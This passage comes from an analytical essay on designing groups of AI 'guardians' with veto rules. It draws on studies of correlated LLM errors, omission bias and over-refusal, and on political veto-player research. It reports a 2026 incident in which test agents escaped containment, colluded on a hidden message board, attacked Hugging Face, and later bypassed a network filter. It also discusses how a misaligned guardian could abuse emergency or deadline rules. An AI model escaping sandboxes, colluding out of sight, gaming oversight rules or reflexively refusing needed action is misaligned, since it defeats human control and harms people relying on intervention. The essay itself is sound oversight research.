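If all five guardians always err together, they are no more accurate than one guardian under any voting rule. The table compares this case with independent errors and with a mixture, in which the guardians all reach the same judgement in half of the cases and judge independently in the other half. Each cell gives the share of real dangers missed, followed by the share of safe cases in which the guardians wrongly intervene.

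| Guardians who must agree | Errors always independent | Errors shared in half of cases | Errors always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.001%, 22.6% | 5.0%, 13.8% | 10%, 5% |
| Three | 0.86%, 0.12% | 5.4%, 2.6% | 10%, 5% |
| All five | 41%, 0.00003% | 25.5%, 2.5% | 10%, 5% |

In the mixed case, where the guardians share some of their errors, joint approval loses most of its advantage over the three-of-five rule. It prevents hardly any additional wrongful interventions but still misses almost five times as many dangers. The extra votes it requires cannot stop a false alarm that all the guardians share, and when the guardians err independently, each extra vote is another chance to miss a real danger.

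*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and finds that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer. In one case, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models. Errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models with shared characteristics. Making each guardian more accurate might therefore also make the guardians' errors less independent.

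The same problem appears in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, the paper reports that the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Excluding questions whose answers might have been in the models' training data barely changed the models' correlation, which was then 0.78. However, surprising events can make even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction, and the comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from a separate study.

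Shared errors also limit how much voting can improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3 per cent of them, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so at least one model had the correct answer to most of the questions the vote got wrong. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

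These tests gave every model the same question. Guardians might share fewer errors if each had its own sensors, records and human informants. For example, a guardian that calls the grid's operators could discover that a log file is false even if four others have accepted it. If all five rely on the same log file, separate training may not help them detect the error.

### Models that lean towards doing nothing

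Joint approval would miss more dangers if guardians also tended to prefer inaction. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from a failure to act. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

Their first experiment compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. Both groups faced 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose unethical practices, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More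 Likely To Say No* reports a similar effect on questions about helping others. People chose the generous option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required no action.

Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed the omission bias. The second used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The experiments also revealed a tendency to answer "no" however the question was worded. In the second experiment, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A guardian with this tendency might refuse when its overseers asked "Do you approve?" but consent when they asked "Do you object?" Designers could ask both questions and investigate any contradiction before counting the vote.

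*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on pairs of dilemmas that reverse what happens by default. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that recommends the driver do nothing in both versions has chosen opposite outcomes for the deer, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They count recommending action both times as action bias.

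The table shows some of their results on 218 pairs.

| Model | Does nothing in both versions | Acts in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

In the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared by size, the larger model had less omission bias. Some models leaned towards action instead, so language models don't always prefer inaction. Lee and colleagues kept only the dilemmas on which models role-playing different schools of moral philosophy disagreed, and this selection raised the measured bias. The eight models in the main test averaged about 30 per cent on the chosen dilemmas, but about 17 per cent on a random sample from the whole collection.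 The inactive answer was always "no", so the test cannot separate a preference for inaction from the habit of answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

Even a moderate bias could matter a great deal under joint approval. If it raised the miss rate of each of five independent guardians from 10 to 25 per cent, they would miss 76 per cent of real dangers under joint approval, but about 10 per cent under a three-of-five rule. Guardians that shared the bias might refuse in many of the same cases, which would reduce the gap between the rules.

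Training may cause the bias, and different training may remove it. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong omission and "no" biases in the version trained as a chatbot. According to Dolan, neither the version without such training nor one trained on data from psychology experiments showed these biases. A builder could therefore train a guardian differently from a chatbot. But if several builders started from ordinary chatbots, their guardians might all have the same reluctance to act.

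Instructions can also change the bias, sometimes for the worse. When Lee and colleagues asked the eight models in their main test to think step by step before answering, average omission bias fell from 30 to 14 per cent, but action bias rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Asking the models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised omission bias to 40 per cent. In this test, the exercise only made the models more likely to recommend doing nothing, although a designer might expect it to make a guardian more careful.

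A model may also decline to answer. In the experiments for *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers had to tell them to choose one of the options. Under joint approval, such a reply could block an intervention, just as an absent guardian could.

There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to guardians. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up. Most of the dilemmas also concern private life, and developers had not trained the tested chatbots to protect human control. Even so, the results show that designers should test each guardian for a bias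 towards inaction, using differently worded versions of the same emergency.

### Groups of models that vote or seek consensus

A few experiments have tested decision rules on groups of models. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three AI agents discuss questions and choose an answer under seven decision rules. The agents in each group all used the same model, either the small or the large version of Meta's Llama 3, but were told to act as different experts. The questions came from three knowledge tests and three reasoning tests.

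Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed for at least three rounds and then voted on their proposed answers. Under the three consensus rules, they revised a shared answer until more than half, more than two-thirds or all three agents agreed, depending on the rule. With the small model, voting was 13.2 points better than consensus on average in the reasoning tests, and consensus was 2.8 points better in the knowledge tests.

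Most of this difference disappeared with the large model. By the same averages, voting led by about 4.4 points in reasoning and consensus by about 0.7 points in knowledge. Under the consensus rules, the small model had often failed to follow the instructions in one reasoning test, a set of murder mysteries. Voting led by 26.4 points on that test with the small model but trailed by 1.3 points with the large one. The choice between voting and consensus therefore seems to matter less for more capable models, although the experiment compared only two models.

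The closest comparison to joint approval is between consensus rules that required a simple majority and those that required all three agents to agree. Scores under the two kinds of rule differed by no more than 2.3 points on every test and with both models. This is a much smaller effect than one would expect from the calculation with five independent guardians. One likely reason is that copies of the same model make many of the same mistakes. Another is that the agents could keep revising their answer until everyone accepted it, whereas a guardian's refusal leaves a threat in place.

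One result does resemble the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. A reading test included some questions that the text did not answer, and the correct response was to say so. On these questions, with the small model, the consensus rules did better than voting, and requiring all three agents to agree did best. Voting did better on questions that the text answered. Stricter agreement seems to have stopped the agents from inventing answers but also made them miss some real ones.

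The agents rarely deadlocked. On one knowledge test with the small model, all three agreed in the first round on about 60 per cent of questions and within four rounds on about 97 per cent. This suggests that AI guardians could agree, but Kaesberg and colleagues attribute much of the agreement to the agents' readiness to accept one another's answers. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59 per cent of discussions ended without a decision.

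Agents that agree too readily are poor checks on one another. Kaesberg and colleagues also gave agents a final answer and asked whether they wanted to challenge it. The agents challenged 75 per cent of deliberately wrong answers. When they could read the discussion that had produced an answer, they challenged about 10 per cent fewer answers overall and 60 per cent fewer on one reasoning test. A guardian that reads the other guardians' arguments before judging the evidence might consent too readily.

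On the same reasoning test, accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points when each agent wrote its own answer before the discussion began, and by 7.4 points when the agents could see one another's proposed answers but could not discuss them. Guardians could similarly record their own judgement of a threat before seeing anyone else's, and exchange evidence afterwards. This would preserve some independence, though it could not correct a blind spot they had all acquired in training.

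## Whether joint approval is too slow in an emergency

Guardians might agree too late. For example, an AI system that is shutting people out of a power grid may disable more equipment every hour. Language models can exchange arguments in seconds, but discussion is only part of the delay, and faster thinking does much less to shorten the rest.

### Four stages of delay

Before the guardians can intervene, one of them has to detect the threat and send the others evidence they can check. They then deliberate about whether the threat is real and what would stop it. If they prefer different remedies, they also have to bargain.

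Faster thinking mainly shortens deliberation. Detection depends on when signs of the threat appear, and an attacker may hide them. Checking evidence can take much longer than reading it. For example, if a guardian suspects that a log is forged, an engineer may need to visit a substation. Bargaining can continue even after every guardian understands the situation, since each may wait for another to give way.

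Having more guardians speeds up detection but slows down approval. Suppose each of five guardians takes an hour on average to notice an attack, independently of the others, and is equally likely to notice it in any given minute. The first will notice after 12 minutes on average. Each of the other four then takes an average of 10 minutes to check the evidence and accept it, and is equally likely to finish in any given minute. The average wait for all four to finish is 10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10 minutes, or about 21 minutes.

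| Arrangement | Minutes until a guardian notices | Minutes for others to check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian acting alone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Five guardians, any one may act | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Five guardians, three must agree | 12 | 5.8 | 17.8 |
| Five guardians, four must agree | 12 | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| Five guardians, all must agree | 12 | 20.8 | 32.8 |

In this example, joint approval takes almost three times as long as letting any one of the five guardians act alone, but only about half as long as relying on a single guardian. If all five depended on the same sensor, they would notice the attack no sooner than one guardian would, and any time spent checking would add to the delay.

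Joint approval also has to wait for the slowest guardian. If one of the four needed two hours to check the evidence, approval would take more than two hours on average, compared with about 20 minutes under a three-of-five rule. Designers could limit the wait by setting a deadline and counting silence as consent, but a guardian with the wrong aims could then get a harmful intervention approved by cutting off the guardian most likely to refuse.

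### Waiting for another guardian to give way

Bargaining can cause long delays even when everyone agrees that something must be done. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses this idea to explain why governments let large deficits and high inflation continue. Ending them requires higher taxes, and each social group wants another to pay most of the increase. The paper models this as a war of attrition, a contest that continues until one side gives up.

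In their model, a fall in tax revenue leaves the government with a deficit, which it covers by borrowing and by inefficient means such as inflation. Either of two groups can block a remedy. The group that concedes pays a fixed share of the new taxes, which is more than half. Each group knows how much the delay hurts it but not how much it hurts the other. A group keeps waiting as long as the harm from waiting a moment longer is smaller than

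(chance that the other concedes in that moment) × (gain if the other concedes)

The longer two groups both refuse to concede, the more each learns about how much the other can bear. Eventually the group that suffers more gives way. Both would have been better off if that group had accepted the same terms at the start.

In the 1989 version of their paper, Alesina and Drazen pointed out that plans often succeed after similar ones have failed. The programme that stabilised France's finances in 1926 closely resembled one from 1924. Israel's successful programme of July 1985 included many measures that the government had rejected. In Britain after the First World War, by contrast, the Conservatives were strong enough to quickly impose a remedy that favoured their own supporters.

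Guardians could face the same problem. Suppose an intruder is moving between hospital and bank computers, and taking either set offline would stop the attack. One guardian is responsible for the hospitals and the other for the banks. Each values keeping its own computers online at 10 and loses 1 for every hour the attack continues. Unlike in Alesina and Drazen's model, both guardians know these figures.

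In the symmetric equilibrium, neither guardian can predict when the other will concede. Each must be indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. An hour of waiting costs 1 and winning is worth 10, so each must concede at a rate of 1/10 per hour. Together they concede at a rate of 2/10 per hour, which gives an average delay of 5 hours. In general, if the prize is *V* and each guardian loses *c* per hour, the average delay is

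*V* / (2*c*)

If the attack instead made each guardian lose 10 an hour, the average delay would fall to half an hour. Each would still expect to lose 5 from waiting, because half an hour at 10 an hour is the same loss as 5 hours at 1 an hour. Faster agreement does not reduce the expected harm here, because the loss per hour rises in the same proportion as the delay falls.

People outside the negotiation may lose much more than the guardians do. Suppose they lose 100 an hour in the slower attack, and a guardian concedes after five hours on average, for a total loss of 500. In the faster attack, the guardians agree ten times sooner, after half an hour on average. At 1,000 an hour, people again lose 500, but at 10,000 an hour they lose 5,000. A guardian that gives less weight to human losses has less reason to concede, so people may have to wait longer for it.

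The formula does not include how fast the guardians think, so two guardians that thought a thousand times faster would wait just as long if the attack did damage at the same pace. An agreement made beforehand would help more. If both knew that banks always go offline first, the banks' guardian would have no reason to hold out. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, explain that sharing the burden equally would also end the delay, since neither side could gain by waiting. The delay would also end if one side were known to suffer more from it, because that side would expect to lose and concede at once.

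### How quickly governments respond to crises

A severe crisis can push one side to concede. Alesina and colleagues cite work by Drazen and Grilli showing that a crisis can even leave society better off, if agreeing sooner saves more than the crisis destroys. Callander and Martin's model of decay likewise predicts faster responses to sudden losses than to gradual ones.

Alesina and colleagues tested these ideas with data on rich and developing countries from 1960 to 2003. They defined a crisis as a budget deficit above 4.75 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and compared countries that elected their president directly with those where parliament or another assembly chose the leader. The table gives the average deficit reduction they associated with a crisis, as a share of GDP.

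| Years after the crisis | Directly elected president | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 5.3 points | 4.0 points |

After one year, countries with directly elected presidents had cut their deficits by more than twice as much as the others. By the fourth year, their cuts were only a third larger. The governments therefore seem to have differed more in how soon they acted than in how much they eventually cut.

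But a directly elected president does not always mean fewer veto players. The United States has such a president and two powerful legislative chambers. Alesina and colleagues also used a seven-point measure of the constraints on a country's leader, which is closer to what veto-player theory describes. They estimated that a crisis led countries to cut their deficits the following year by about 3.6 points of GDP where constraints were weakest and about 1.2 points where they were strongest.

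This supports the worry that vetoes delay emergency action, although a year is a very long time in an AI emergency. Unusually large deficits may also shrink without new policies, for example when a recession ends. Alesina and colleagues warn that a government that can act quickly may make its opponents bear most of the cost. A guardian that could act without the others' consent might likewise respond sooner but choose a remedy that spares its own builder.

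### Too few vetoes and too many in the Asian financial crisis

A quick decision can cause harm if the next one reverses it. In *Institutions and Investors*, MacIntyre (2001) argued that governments with very few veto players are risky for investors because nothing stops them from abandoning their promises, while those with very many are risky because they cannot change a failing policy in time. He expected the risk to be lowest somewhere in between.

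He compared four Southeast Asian countries during the financial crisis that began in 1997, measuring the damage by total investment, foreign capital flows and economic growth.

| Country | Veto players | Main policy problem | Damage from 1996 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 (the president) | Abrupt reversals | Most severe |
| Malaysia | 1 (the ruling coalition) | Abrupt reversals | Severe |
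| Philippines | 3 | Neither problem was extreme | Least severe |
| Thailand | At least 6 | Failure to act | Severe |

Thailand's government took office in late 1996 with plans to cut spending and repair the country's weak finance companies. Its cabinet accepted the first cuts, but when the economy worsened and the finance minister asked for more, resistance grew because the cuts threatened projects the governing parties wanted for their supporters. In March 1997 the government ordered ten finance companies to raise more capital within 60 days, but financial shares fell heavily when trading resumed. The currency collapsed on 2 July.

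The Thai parties had few ideological differences, so Tsebelis's theory might treat several of them as absorbed. MacIntyre counted every party because each had a reason to withhold its consent until it got something in return. Guardians with almost identical aims could cause similar delays if each could demand concessions for its vote. Asking them only what level of human control they prefer would not reveal this problem.

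Indonesia and Malaysia suggest what could go wrong without vetoes. A guardian acting alone might shut down a bank's AI system in the morning, restore it at noon and shut it down again that evening. However quickly the guardian acted, the bank could not plan around its decisions. Joint approval would prevent these reversals, but a looser rule that required two or three guardians to agree might also prevent them.

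The Philippines had the lowest credit rating of the four countries in September 1996, so it did not simply start from a stronger position. Still, MacIntyre acknowledged that so few cases could not demonstrate anything strongly. Indonesia did much worse than Malaysia, although he counted one veto player in each. His explanation was that a party could restrain Malaysia's leader, whereas nobody could restrain Indonesia's president. His evidence suggests that both extremes are risky, but it does not show how many guardians should hold a veto.

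### Lockdowns and the veto players that governments bypassed

The COVID-19 pandemic is a more direct test of speed, because many governments faced the same threat within a few weeks. *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies* (Jahn, 2023) examined the first wave in 2020 and found that veto players did little to restrain governments imposing lockdowns but had a strong influence when governments lifted them.

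Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, studied up to 31 European countries. They measured how quickly each government responded by how few confirmed cases its country had when it announced school closures or a national lockdown. Minority governments, coalitions with more parties and countries with two-chamber parliaments were not significantly slower, but countries with powerful regional governments tended to wait for more cases.

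Governments may have bypassed the usual vetoes, which would explain why these results seem to contradict the prediction that more vetoes cause more delay. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that governments moved decisions to a small group of ministers and avoided parliaments and long cabinet negotiations. Jahn likewise concludes that governments suspended the usual checks at first and restored them after the peak. Guardians under a strict rule of joint approval could not bypass a refusal in this way. If the rule allowed them to do so in an emergency, a guardian with the wrong aims could declare an emergency to escape the others' vetoes.

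The evidence has other weaknesses. Toshkov and colleagues tested each factor separately and, in their main analysis, adjusted only for population. With so few countries, they could easily have missed a modest effect. They found that more right-wing governments acted faster, whereas Jahn found that left-wing governments did. *Qualitative comparative analysis of policies implemented by 26 European countries* concludes that countries where fewer parties held power were more inclined to impose lockdowns, though this is mainly about whether they acted, not how soon.

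Some of the longest delays may have come before anyone had proposed a measure to veto. Toshkov and colleagues estimate that governments scoring one standard deviation higher on effectiveness waited until they had almost three times as many cases before closing schools. Countries rated as better prepared for a pandemic were also slower. Capable governments may have waited because they were too confident that they could manage the outbreak. Countries that the virus reached early also acted at higher case numbers, but the link with effectiveness remained after allowing for this. Similarly, a guardian might delay an intervention because it overestimates its ability to contain the threat later, even if the other guardians would consent at once.

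### A fast track for emergency measures

Some reformers want to speed up lawmaking in the United States by letting the president send bills to Congress for a vote without amendments or filibusters. In *Flexibility or Stability?*, Judd and Rothenberg compared this fast track with ordinary lawmaking, in which several legislators and the president can each block a bill. Their model includes people whose plans depend on policy staying the same.

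Suppose the best policy is at 1 today and is equally likely to be at 1 or −1 tomorrow. Citizens' loss is the squared distance between the actual policy and the best one. On the fast track, a president who wants what citizens want chooses the best policy each time. Ordinary lawmaking keeps policy at the median legislator's ideal of 0 in both periods, so citizens lose 1 in each period.

But stability also encourages investment. Suppose a citizen who invests *c* gains

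4*c* − *k* · (1 + *m*²) · *c*²

where *m* is how far policy moves between the two periods and *k* measures the cost of investing. If *k* is 2, the citizen invests 1 under ordinary lawmaking and gains 2, for a total of 1 after subtracting the policy loss. On the fast track, policy may move by 2, so the citizen invests only a third and gains about 0.67. Ordinary lawmaking is therefore better for the citizen, even though the president always chooses the best current policy. If *k* is 4, investment matters less. Ordinary lawmaking then gives the citizen a total of 0 and the fast track about 0.33.

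In Judd and Rothenberg's model, the fast track is never worse for citizens if there is no investment to protect and the president shares their aims. When the two possible best policies are equally far from 0, the fast track becomes more attractive as they move further apart. A sudden attack may fit this case, because the right action can change completely within an hour. Rules for routine shutdowns are different, because hospitals and banks need to know when they can rely on their AI systems. But the model does not measure response times, and guardians cannot assume that whoever drafts an emergency measure shares people's aims.

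A guardian system could have its own fast track, in which any guardian may propose an emergency measure and the measure passes if a majority accepts it within an hour. With three guardians, this works like the two-of-three rule. The guardians at 5 and 9 could raise human control from 4 without the consent of the guardian at 2. The guardian at 2 would need another guardian's support to lower it.

Under the American plan, later Congresses could undo a fast-track law only through the ordinary process, with all its vetoes. If guardians copied this feature, a majority could impose a hasty measure that a single guardian could then keep in force indefinitely. Emergency measures would need to expire, or to require growing majorities to stay in force, as in Ackerman's plan.

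### Nine days in July 2026

An attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, gives some idea of how long detection can take. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. No guardian system was involved, so the incident does not test joint approval. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it.

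| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

OpenAI discovered the attack about nine days after it started and a week after it ended. Taking five more hours to get other parties' consent would have added only about 2 per cent to the nine-day delay, so better detection would have mattered far more than a faster vote.

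The approval rule matters more when detection is quick. If a guardian had noticed the attack within an hour, a five-hour negotiation would have accounted for most of the delay. Even then, intervening after six hours could have stopped most of an attack that lasted up to three days. An attack that finished in ten minutes would leave no time for such a negotiation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the incident in August 2026. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. AI systems can evidently share information on a large scale, so guardians might be able to exchange evidence quickly. But the incident shows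 that separation between AI agents can fail, and joint approval depends on separation to keep guardians from going wrong together.

About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, but their abstention could not stop the other 700 because no rule required their consent. A veto could have helped here, because the danger came from an action rather than a failure to act.

### Pausing alone and slowing down together

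After the attack, OpenAI repeatedly halted some of its own work. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the broader pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

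OpenAI could make these decisions without another company's consent. A joint slowdown has been harder to arrange. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

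On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord did not set a common pace for AI development.

A war of attrition could explain part of this difference. Each company may benefit if its rivals slow down first, so each has a reason to wait. But Zuckerberg may have judged the danger differently, and OpenAI had its own recent incidents to deal with. The decisions also differ in scale, since a company loses much less by pausing some of its training for two weeks than an entire industry would by slowing down for years.

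A company that can pause without outside approval can also resume without it. OpenAI decided on its own when to stop its largest run and when to restart it, and outsiders who wanted the pause to continue had no vote. Requiring outsiders' consent to resume would make a pause more dependable, but it might also make a company reluctant to begin one.

Each guardian could be allowed to stop its own builder's AI systems immediately but need joint approval to act against anyone else's. This would avoid bargaining over a company's own agents and limit the damage one bad guardian could do. But the builder may be slow to discover that its systems are the source of the threat. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.
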